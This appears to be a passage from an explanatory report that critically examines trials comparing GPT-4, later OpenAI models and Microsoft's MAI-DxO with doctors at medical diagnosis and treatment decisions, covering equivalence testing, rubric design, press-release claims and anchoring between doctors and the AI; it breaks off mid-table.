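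*No significant difference* correctly describes such a result, but it doesn't mean that the two are equal. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains the distinction with an invented study of red deer. A biologist wants to know whether the animals' heart rate differs between walking and rutting, and decides beforehand that a difference of less than 10 beats a minute would not matter. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p = 0.245), but this doesn't show whether a difference large enough to matter has been ruled out. The confidence interval does. If it lies entirely between −10 and 10, the biologist can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If it extends beyond −10, a difference that matters is still possible and the study is inconclusive.

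Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect, and Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers make this error. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on methods for comparing hospitals, describes an older survey of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. Of these, 59 claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had failed to find a difference. Only 23% of the 88 used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

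An equivalence trial starts with that margin, the largest difference that its designers would accept as unimportant. If the margin is Δ, the trial shows equivalence when

−Δ < lower end of the interval, and upper end of the interval < Δ

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for drug trials, applies this rule to the 95% confidence interval. Goh and colleagues set no margin because they were not running an equivalence trial. Their interval ran from −7.2 to 9.0 points, so their result would not have shown equivalence with any margin of nine points or less.

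An equivalence margin above nine points would be hard to defend. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, argues that a difference that researchers would find noteworthy in an ordinary trial cannot count as negligible in an equivalence trial. Goh and colleagues present a gain of 6.5 points as an improvement in doctors' reasoning, so by that argument the margin would have to be below 6.5. Halsey allows a narrower 90% interval for equivalence tests, but for this comparison it would run from roughly −6 to 8, and the result would still fail to show equivalence.

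A hospital that wants to keep a doctor in charge might ask only whether doctors using GPT-4 are much worse than GPT-4 alone. A non-inferiority trial tests this by checking one end of the interval. Here that end is nine points in GPT-4's favour, so the claim that assisted doctors are not much worse also fails at any reasonable margin.

A trial also needs enough doctors to show equivalence. Goh and colleagues aimed for at least 84. They based this number on 13 practice cases from three people and chose it so that the trial would probably detect a difference between the two groups of doctors. Axelsson points out that such a calculation is of little use for judging whether a trial can show equivalence, which needs its own calculation, often with a target of a 90% chance of success. As a rough guide, showing that two groups of doctors differ by no more than three points would take nearly 500 doctors,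 if the groups were truly equal and their scores varied as much as they did here. Adding doctors would not be enough for a comparison with GPT-4 alone, because the model's score would still be uncertain.

Another weakness of equivalence trials is that careless work can make two treatments look alike, whereas in an ordinary trial it usually makes it harder to show that one treatment beats another. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, warns in its statistical guidance that many flaws in design or conduct will bias an equivalence trial towards finding equivalence. A crude rubric could do the same if it missed real differences in the quality of answers. The treatment trial's rubrics did detect a difference between the two groups of doctors, which partly eases this concern, but they may still have missed differences between a doctor's answer and a chatbot's.

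An equivalence comparison also needs a credible standard, such as an older treatment already supported by good evidence. GPT-4 alone was not an established standard for treatment decisions, and this trial did not firmly show that it beat doctors using search and reference works.

The paper's description of the scores as "comparable" is fair for the averages. Armitage reworded this to say that doctors performed "as well as" the chatbot, which readers will take to mean that the two were found to be equal. The result doesn't support Chen's older view that a human and a computer together would do better than either alone, but it doesn't refute it either, since the interval includes an advantage of up to seven points for the assisted doctors.

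The two averages could also be close because some doctors pasted GPT-4's answers into the form unchanged, which would earn them about the same score as GPT-4. Goh and colleagues leave a systematic study of how the doctors used the model to future work, and the scores don't show whether doctors weighed its suggestions or copied them. The difference could matter a lot to a patient, because only a doctor who weighs the suggestions is likely to notice an invented kidney disease.

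### Did GPT-4 outperform unassisted doctors?

Armitage's claim that GPT-4 "outperformed" unassisted doctors is based on an adjusted advantage of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 15.4, p = 0.074). If there were no true difference, about 7% of such trials would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Goh and colleagues used the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which is less than 5%.

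The estimated advantage of GPT-4 alone over unassisted doctors is thus slightly larger than that of the assisted doctors, 7.3 points against 6.5, yet only the smaller one is statistically significant. The reason is again that a single participant produced all of GPT-4's answers. (The figure of 7.3 happens to be the same as the raw gap between the two groups of doctors, but it measures something else. The raw gap between GPT-4 and unassisted doctors is 8.0.)

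The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and a p-value of 0.074 is not evidence that GPT-4 was no better. Most of the interval lies on GPT-4's side, and the best single guess is that it scored higher on these cases, so "Probably scored higher" would have been a fair headline. But the release was inconsistent about differences that were not statistically significant, reporting one as a victory for the chatbot and another as a tie. The case for chatbots beating doctors has since become stronger. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model often outperformed both doctors and GPT-4, including on decisions about care.

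The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also a side question from the beginning. Goh and colleagues registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register where researchers describe their plans. A copy of the entry on the website Syfrah (2024) lists only two groups, doctors with GPT-4 and doctors without it, and two outcomes, the score and the time spent. Another copy, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Reasoning on Management Cases With Large Language Models*, also describes only these two groups.

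An unregistered comparison gives researchers more freedom to choose what to report after seeing the results. There is no sign that they misused that freedom here. They included all five runs of each case, and the graders marked these blind, alongside the doctors' answers, before anyone analysed the data. A smaller problem is that the register and the paper disagree on dates. Syfrah lists the entry as first submitted on 20 December 2023 and the trial as starting on 28 December, but the paper gives a start date of 30 November. If the paper is right, the researchers registered their plan about three weeks after the first session.

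### More time, longer answers or better thinking?

The 6.5-point gain for doctors with GPT-4 is the trial's firmest result, but it has several possible explanations. GPT-4 may have given the doctors good advice. They may also have scored higher because they spent longer on each case or wrote more.

Doctors with GPT-4 spent longer on each case, averaging 13 minutes 22 seconds compared with 11 minutes 30 seconds for doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference was 119 seconds, with a confidence interval from 17 to 221. In both groups, doctors who took more time tended to score higher, by 0.6 points for each additional minute. At that rate, two more minutes would correspond to a little over one point. When the researchers adjusted for time, the gain from GPT-4 fell by about that much, from 6.5 points to 5.4.

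Length made more difference. Each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, which is not surprising when wrong answers lost no points under the rubrics. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. That drop implies that the doctors using GPT-4 wrote roughly 900 more characters per case, or around 150 words.

| Adjustment | Gain from GPT-4, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
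|---|---|---|
| None beyond the main model | 6.5 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Time spent | 5.4 | 1.7 to 9.0 |
| Length of answers | 3.7 | 0.7 to 6.7 |
| Time and length together | 3.3 | 0.4 to 6.1 |

After adjusting for both time and length, about half of the original gain remains. On the atrial fibrillation case, that remaining 3.3 percentage points would be three-quarters of one rubric point. The interval only just excludes zero, and the researchers added these checks after the trial. They conclude that time and length cannot explain the whole improvement, which their data narrowly support.

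However, 3.3 can't be taken as the benefit with padding removed, because the time doctors took and the length of their answers were partly consequences of having GPT-4. If the chatbot prompts a doctor to add a sentence about asking what the patient wants, the answer becomes both longer and better, and adjusting for length removes some of that real help. Doctors who write more may also be more careful or knowledgeable, and a character count doesn't distinguish useful sentences from useless ones. Because random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, 6.5 remains the best estimate of how access to GPT-4 affected the scores, but these adjustments can't show how much of it reflects better decisions.

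Goh and colleagues suggest that using GPT-4 may also have helped by serving as a "time out", in which doctors stopped to consider the patient's circumstances. They noticed that doctors with GPT-4 more often seemed to show empathy towards patients and colleagues in difficult situations, though they give no count. They suspect that this came partly from how OpenAI trained the model, since human raters tend to prefer empathetic answers. If so, some of the empathetic wording in the doctors' answers may have come from the chatbot.

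Adjusting for time doesn't fully test whether pausing explains the higher scores, because a doctor can spend two minutes reconsidering a plan or two minutes typing. As a better test, the researchers propose adding a group of doctors who have no chatbot but are prompted to pause and consider other factors. If that group scored as well as the doctors with GPT-4, a simple checklist might help as much without the risk of invented facts. If it scored no better than the unassisted doctors, the chatbot's content would be the more likely cause. Goh and colleagues expect both played a part. In the 2025 release, Armitage reported that Chen also left the question open.

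The extra time would also need checking in practice. Two more minutes on a hard case is a small delay if it prevents a bad decision, but the trial did not measure whether it did, or what doctors would do with a full waiting room. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of chatbots as aids to surgical decisions, reports both the 6.5-point gain and the additional time, and treats the trial as indirect evidence. The review says that studies of this kind do not establish that help from chatbots works in decisions around real operations.

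### Were the assisted doctors' decisions safer?

Goh and colleagues report "little to no difference" in the likelihood or extent of harm. Beth Israel Deaconess said when announcing the trial that doctors using chatbots "made safer decisions", but that claim is not in the paper.

Rodman's separate blind ratings of the likelihood and severity of harm did not consistently favour either group. Rodman rated the likelihood of harm as medium or high for 12.7% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 14.3% of those from doctors without it.

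Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center based the claim in its release on a different result, the share of responses that could lead to mild or moderate harm. The release gave this as 3.7% for doctors with GPT-4 and 5.3% for doctors without it. The published paper gives 4.0% instead of 3.7%, which narrows the difference from 1.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The medical center said that the ratings for severe harm were nearly identical, but it left out the share of responses with a high likelihood of harm. That share was larger with GPT-4 and is the result least favourable to the chatbot. The release also said the doctors' responses carried a "lower likelihood" of mild-to-moderate harm, which mixes Rodman's separate scales for likelihood and severity.

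Taken alone, the high-likelihood figures suggest that GPT-4 made doctors more dangerous, but that conclusion is no better supported than the opposite one. The paper gives these percentages without confidence intervals, and small differences in one person's ratings can go either way by chance. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. It was not among the outcomes listed on the trial register, and the August 2024 preprint had no harm ratings.

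"Little to no difference" is closer to the evidence than "safer", but as a statement about safety it has the same weakness as the claim that doctors matched the chatbot. Nobody set a limit beforehand on how much additional harm would be acceptable, or showed that the true difference fell within it. A hospital would most want to rule out severe harm. To show that giving doctors GPT-4 does not increase severe harm, a trial would need a planned safety comparison with more than one rater.

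## Testing diagnosis: where chatbots outscored doctors

GPT-4 outscored unassisted doctors by a statistically significant margin on diagnosis, while its smaller lead on treatment decisions could have been due to chance. In their 2024 diagnosis trial of 50 doctors, Goh and colleagues found a median score of 92% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. They estimated the difference at 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median of 76%, so access to it seems to have helped them little.

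### How the diagnosis trial awarded its 19 points

The six vignettes came from a set of 105 real cases that other researchers had used in 1994 to test four diagnostic computer programs. Nobody has published the cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Four doctors on the team each read at least 50 cases and agreed on six, avoiding very rare diseases and cases with only a few plausible diagnoses. They also reworded phrases that would give the answer away. For example, they replaced "livedo reticularis", a skin pattern that points to particular diseases, with "purple, red, lacy rash".

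For each case, the doctors filled in a grid. They named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests.

| Part of the answer | How it earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | 1 for each plausible one | 3 |
| Findings that support them | up to 2 for each diagnosis | 6 |
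| Findings that count against them | up to 2 for each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one | 2 |
| Next steps | up to 2 for all of them together | 2 |
| Total | | 19 |

The paper reports scores of 79% and 84%, which match 15 and 16 points out of a total of 19. Its description of the next steps could also mean two points for each of the three, which would make the total 23, but no whole or half number of points out of 23 gives either percentage.

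Twelve of the 19 points are for evidence and only two are for the final diagnosis, so a doctor who argues well for three plausible diseases and then picks the wrong one can still score 89%. Goh and colleagues designed the score this way to assess reasoning as well as accuracy. GPT-4's 92% is therefore a share of the points available, not the share of cases in which it named the right disease. Some of its lead may have come from filling in the grid more fully than a doctor with an hour for six cases would.

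The researchers also compared the two groups of doctors on the final diagnosis alone. The odds of at least a partly correct diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 4.0. GPT-4 may have helped doctors find the right disease more than the overall score suggests, but the trial was too small to tell.

One rubric point is worth about five percentage points. GPT-4 alone therefore led by about three rubric points per case (16 percentage points), and the two groups of doctors differed by less than half a rubric point (two percentage points). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of eight percentage points, or about one and a half rubric points.

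### Why access to GPT-4 did not help much

Three transcripts were lost to technical problems, but the other 22 show that every doctor given the chatbot at least tried it. These doctors took no longer than the others, with a median of 519 seconds per case compared with 565. In the treatment trial, doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer.

Goh and colleagues think prompting may explain the result. As in the treatment trial, they had refined their own prompt, while the doctors had no training in writing one. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the 2026 trial that reused these cases, also cites poor prompting as a proposed explanation.

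If prompting was the problem, frequent chatbot users should have gained more from GPT-4. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained an estimated five percentage points (−7 to 16), while the others lost half a point (−8 to 7). The difference is in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap so much that it is weak evidence.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* attributes two further explanations to the researchers: doctors stayed too close to an opinion they had already formed or seen (anchoring), and they dismissed good suggestions from the chatbot. The trial paper discusses neither, but it proposes that chatbots could point out findings that don't fit a doctor's diagnosis, which might help with both problems.

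According to the review, the trial tested none of these explanations. They call for different remedies. For example, training doctors to write better prompts would do little for one who already gets the right answer from the chatbot and rejects it. Researchers could test the prompting explanation by giving half of the doctors a ready-made prompt. They could also check the saved transcripts to see how often GPT-4 suggested the right disease to a doctor who then wrote down another. To study anchoring, they could vary whether the doctor or the AI goes first, as the 2026 trial did.

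### A newer model on published cases

On 30 April 2026, six days after the Stanford release, the journal *Science* published a much larger set of tests. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. Unlike GPT-4, o1-preview works through a problem at length before answering. Seven of the eight people who co-wrote all three Stanford-led trials also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on their work.

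The hardest cases came from the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a puzzling case before the journal reveals the diagnosis. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. Across 143 cases, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78.3% and ranked it first in 52%. On 70 cases also used to test GPT-4, o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

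Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's results on 101 of the cases with doctors' results from an earlier study; no doctors took this test alongside the model. The model did better, both on its first diagnosis and on its top ten diagnoses.

Some of these cases might have been in the model's training data. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a moderate advantage from memory. Even so, 73.5% is a strong result on cases the model could not have memorised.

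Brodeur and colleagues also used 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, and graded how well o1-preview explained its reasoning in writing. It earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents. On the same cases, they counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones a doctor must consider at once, appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses. On this measure, which was the closest to patient safety, o1-preview was not significantly better than attendings, residents or GPT-4.

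The team also gave o1-preview the six vignettes from the 2024 trial. Its median score was 97%, and its estimated lead over unassisted doctors was 20.2 percentage points, compared with 16 for GPT-4. But o1-preview's lead was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9), partly because the researchers collected only one answer per case, compared with three from GPT-4. GPT-4 had already scored 92%, so this test has little room to show improvement.

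The paper's abstract describes a baseline of "hundreds of physicians". Most of them come from an experiment in which 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. Far fewer doctors took part in the comparisons on naming a disease. On the probability questions, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4 overall, but it was much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at interpreting test results in a case of possible heart disease.

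### Emergency-room records at three stages

The emergency-room experiment used records of real patients instead of teaching cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave the full o1 model and two attending physicians in internal medicine the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The model and each physician listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of care. The table shows how often the list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

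| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the two doctors for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients. The differences were significant at the first two stages but not at the third. The model's advantage was largest at triage, when the least information was available and a good suggestion could change the most. But the experiment included only two doctors, so it is weak evidence of how o1 would compare with doctors in general.

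*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes what the records contained. At triage they held a nurse's notes, the patient's vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. The second stage added the emergency doctor's history, examination and medical reasoning, along with laboratory results and written reports on scans. The third added the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. Both o1 and the two comparison doctors could read what other clinicians already suspected, which keeps the comparison fair. But o1 was giving a second opinion on patients whom clinicians had already questioned, examined and begun to diagnose.

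To hide who had written each list, the researchers used software to put all the lists in the same format. Two other doctors then graded them. One answered "can't tell" about the source of 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified it for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, that grader was nearly always right when guessing, but guessed too rarely to have affected the results much. The two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so judging whether a diagnosis was "very close" involved a good deal of opinion.

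Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim that the model "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that o1 had made no decisions in real time and managed no patients. The researchers similarly call the experiment a proof of concept in their paper. Emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and whether to admit them before anyone knows the exact diagnosis.

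### Microsoft's system for ordering tests step by step

Doctors normally gather information step by step, using each answer or test result to decide what to ask or order next. None of these experiments let the model work this way, although Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which tests it would order in 136 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, and it chose correctly in 87.5%. Microsoft built an experiment that does, and on 22 October 2026 *Science* published the company's results for the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which it had first announced in 2025 in Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*.

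Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 of the same journal's difficult cases into an exercise that begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A doctor or an AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and releases only what the participant asks for. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper gives a plausible made-up result without identifying it as such. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and judged that none had given away the diagnosis.

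MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After each round the panel asks more questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

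Each visit to question or examine the patient costs $300, however many questions it includes. Test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 price list. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

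Nori and colleagues reported these averages in the preprint:

| | Correct diagnosis | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. With a budget, the panel of five raised accuracy by about one percentage point and cut the cost by more than two-thirds. It improved the accuracy of weaker models more.

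The 21 doctors Microsoft recruited scored 19.9% overall, and the best of them scored 41%. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, chatbots or any other outside source, because the original cases are online and they might have found the answers there. That was a reasonable precaution, but it left them with less help than the "unassisted" doctors in the Stanford-led trials, who could use UpToDate and the internet.

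In its October 2026 results, Microsoft reported 83% accuracy for MAI-DxO on the journal cases, 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references, and 22% for doctors without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A cheaper version of the system scored 81%. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

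Restricting doctors' use of references makes the AI's advantage sound much larger. The preprint's abstract described the AI as four times as accurate as doctors, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was "more than twice as accurate". The second figure fits the comparison with doctors who had references, where the gap was still very large at 47 percentage points. It is the better figure to quote because real doctors can look things up.

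Headlines differed in how clearly they described the test. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) included the word "simulated". The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ended with "Than Real Doctors" and didn't mention the simulation, which appeared in the line below.

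### Which doctors, and on which diagnoses?

The claim that chatbots outperform doctors at diagnosing "many diseases" has much more support now than in 2024, when the evidence came from six vignettes. Newer models have outscored doctors on hundreds of difficult cases and, at two of three stages, on real hospital records. But most doctors in these comparisons were generalists. In the 2024 trial, 44 of the 50 worked in internal medicine, and half had been in practice for three years or less. The two doctors in the emergency-room experiment were internists, not emergency physicians.

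A generalist who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master every case in their test, and they ask whether it would be fairer to compare the system with a whole hospital team. None of these studies made that comparison. The comparison with a lone generalist is still relevant to patients who can't reach a specialist, and the researchers say such a system might help in remote and poorly resourced clinics.

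The choice of cases also limits the claim. The *New England Journal of Medicine* picks difficult, instructive cases, and no patient in Microsoft's set of 304 was healthy or had a trivial illness. The preprint therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. In an ordinary clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause, a system that always looks for a rare disease could cause a lot of unnecessary testing. The emergency-room records are more realistic, but they also come only from patients ill enough to be admitted.

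In nearly all of these tests, clinicians had also gathered and written up the information before the model saw it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse with the messier data of everyday practice than with tidy cases, and their tests included no images or sounds. In a commentary published with their paper in *Science*, Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor" (quoted by allenlimd in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*).

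Microsoft's test goes further than the others because the system has to choose its own questions. But the gatekeeper answers them accurately and in clinical language. When the panel asked about hand sanitiser, it got an immediate admission, which a doctor could not have counted on from a real patient.

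## Choosing who goes first, the doctor or the AI

Access to GPT-4 hardly raised doctors' scores in the 2024 diagnosis trial, although the model did very well on the same cases alone. Everett and colleagues wanted to know whether doctors would gain more from a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration, and whether the doctor or the AI should give the first opinion. In their trial, doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with only conventional resources. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance.

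### How the doctors and GPT-4 worked together

The researchers customised GPT-4 with instructions that it receives before every conversation. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) print a version of these instructions in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a follow-up study by some of the same researchers. Under these instructions, GPT-4 asks the doctor for the case, then waits for the doctor to choose whether to add an assessment before the analysis begins.

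Doctors in the AI-first group pasted only the case into GPT-4. Its reply contained a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, seven next steps, and an invitation to discuss them.

Doctors in the AI-second group first answered the case themselves using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input and to show that analysis first. It then had to merge the two sets of ideas, label each item as coming from the AI, the doctor or both, and comment on whether to keep the items that only the doctor had listed. The doctors read this output and could discuss it with GPT-4 before revising their answers or leaving them unchanged.

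The researchers call the merged view a synthesis. Their example of one is a table with a short critique of every diagnosis, including those GPT-4 proposed. AI-second doctors were meant to see the synthesis straight after the AI's analysis. It was optional for AI-first doctors, so some may have finished without seeing it.

Doctors joined online in groups of up to five, and Selin Everett ran every session. Each session began with a live demonstration of how to paste a case into the tool. Doctors had an hour for up to six vignettes and were reminded that the AI could be wrong. The researchers randomised whole sessions, not individual doctors, which left 27 doctors in the AI-first group and 43 in the AI-second group. By chance, the AI-first group had a larger share of doctors who had rarely or never used generative AI (41%, compared with 26%) and a larger share who worked at Beth Israel Deaconess.

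To score conventional resources, the researchers used the AI-second group's first answers, which those doctors wrote before seeing any AI output. There was no separate group of unassisted doctors. To score AI alone, they used 30 of GPT-4's first replies to AI-first doctors, five for each vignette. Two physicians graded each answer on the 19-point rubric from the 2024 trial. For GPT-4, they counted only the top three diagnoses and the first three next steps. The instructions had not asked GPT-4 to rank its next steps by importance, so this may have lowered its score.

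### Scores with the AI first and second

| | Average score | Answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted doctors (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% | 146 |
| AI-second, final answers | 82% | 146 |
| AI-first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The 90% for AI alone in the paper's abstract is a median, while the doctors' figures there are averages. The comparable figure for GPT-4 alone is 87%, only two points above the AI-first doctors. Everett and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.20) but give no confidence interval, so this trial doesn't show that assisted doctors match the AI either.

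The adjusted gain over conventional resources was 9.9 percentage points for AI-first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 for AI-second (4.0 to 9.6). That is nearly two rubric points per case for AI-first and a little over one for AI-second. Much of the improvement came from a drop in very low scores in both groups.

AI-first doctors scored 3.0 percentage points higher than AI-second doctors, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Even so, the interval allows for a sizeable advantage for AI-first but only a very small one for AI-second. The uncertainty may be somewhat greater than the interval shows, because the analysis accounts for differences between doctors and between cases but not between sessions.

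The difference was clearer on the four rubric points for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (1.1 to 16), or about a third of one rubric point. The two groups scored almost the same on the possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them.

Another trial needs to confirm this result. Everett and colleagues compared these scores with a t-test, a simple comparison of two averages that does not account for several answers coming from the same doctor. Ignoring this can make a difference look more certain than it is. They say the actionable score was a planned secondary outcome, but it is not among the outcomes in Syfrah's copy of the trial's public register entry. According to that copy, the entry was first submitted on 11 February 2025, 18 days after the last doctor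 took part, but Everett and colleagues say registration began on 16 December 2024.

### When a second opinion helped and when it hurt

Each doctor in the AI-second group committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so individual answers can be compared before and after. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps changed as follows:

| Change in score (out of 4) | Cases |
|---|---|
| Up 4 points | 8 |
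| Up 3 points | 5 |
| Up 2 points | 16 |
| Up 1 point | 23 |
| No change | 83 |
| Down 1 point | 11 |
| Down 2 points | 1 |

These figures add up to 147, one more than the 146 cases in the analysis. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which makes no practical difference.

Scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In eight cases the doctor went from no points to all four. Many of the 83 unchanged scores could not have risen, since 61 first answers had already earned full marks. Of the 85 or so answers that could have improved, about six in ten did.

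The net gain was 89 points, or about 0.6 per case. That is nearly half of the AI-second group's total improvement, though this part of the rubric carries only four of the 19 points. Longer answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because a better final diagnosis takes no more words than a worse one.

Scores fell in 12 cases, or 8%. Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI can interfere with a doctor's performance, and they call for estimates of how often this happens and how badly it could hurt patients. A drop of one rubric point might mean that the doctor replaced the right diagnosis with a vaguer one or removed a useful test, and the published scores don't show which.

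AI-second doctors, who formed an opinion before using the AI, averaged 688 seconds per case and AI-first doctors averaged 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six AI-second doctors had not followed the procedure in every case, for example by pasting in the vignette without their own answers. Without those six, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. But excluding doctors from only one group undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

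The open discussion at the end may have mattered less than its designers hoped. Fourteen of the 43 AI-second doctors entered nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the AI's output. Only three of the 27 AI-first doctors skipped the discussion. AI-second doctors were more likely to thank the tool or praise its ideas. Nearly all doctors in both groups agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. The researchers do not report whether that included the doctors whose scores fell.

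### Doctors anchoring on the AI

An AI's opinion can anchor a doctor who reads it first. If a patient is short of breath and the AI's list has a blood clot in the lung at the top, the doctor may look for signs of a clot and give too little thought to pneumonia. Everett and colleagues suspect that anchoring is more likely when the AI goes first. They cite *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), which studied the order of opinions with veterinary radiologists and found a similar effect.

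Nobody can tell from the trial which of the AI-first doctors' answers the AI had changed, because those doctors didn't write down what they thought before reading the AI's list.

The scores can't settle the matter either, because GPT-4 alone did better than unassisted doctors on these six cases. A doctor pulled towards its answers would usually gain points, so the AI-first group's lead on the final diagnosis and next steps could be a result of anchoring rather than better reasoning. On cases where the AI is wrong, the same pull would lower the score. To tell anchoring from better reasoning, researchers would need to include cases with deliberate mistakes in the AI's advice and compare how often doctors accept them when the AI goes first and when the doctor does.

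### The AI anchoring on doctors

Everett noticed while reading the transcripts that GPT-4's "independent" analysis often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in. After the trial, the team checked this in 29 conversations from each group, drawn from two of the six vignettes. They counted how often GPT-4's analysis included every item on the original lists from doctors in the AI-second group. They used the AI-first conversations for comparison, where GPT-4 had not seen any doctor's list, so any overlap came from the case itself.

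All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's analysis in 48% of AI-second conversations (14) and 3% of AI-first ones (one). For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers had explicitly instructed GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's input, but the model already had that input, and the instruction did not keep its analysis independent.

The comparison used only two vignettes, and GPT-4o, a later version of the model, judged which items matched. But the gap in diagnoses is far too large for a few doubtful matches to explain, and the follow-up study found the same pattern on a larger scale. Lopez and colleagues took 92 sets of answers that 28 doctors had written in the trial and ran GPT-4o on each case 20 times with and without them. For the 67 sets they classed as adequate, GPT-4o included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 8.3%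 of runs without the doctor's answers and 79.4% of runs with them.

Some overlap is harmless, since a good doctor's list should resemble a good AI's. The danger is in the other 25 sets, where the doctor had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The table shows how often GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis for those cases. It omits case 3 because every doctor had listed the correct diagnosis.

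| Vignette | Doctors who missed the diagnosis | GPT-4o on the case alone | GPT-4o after seeing their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
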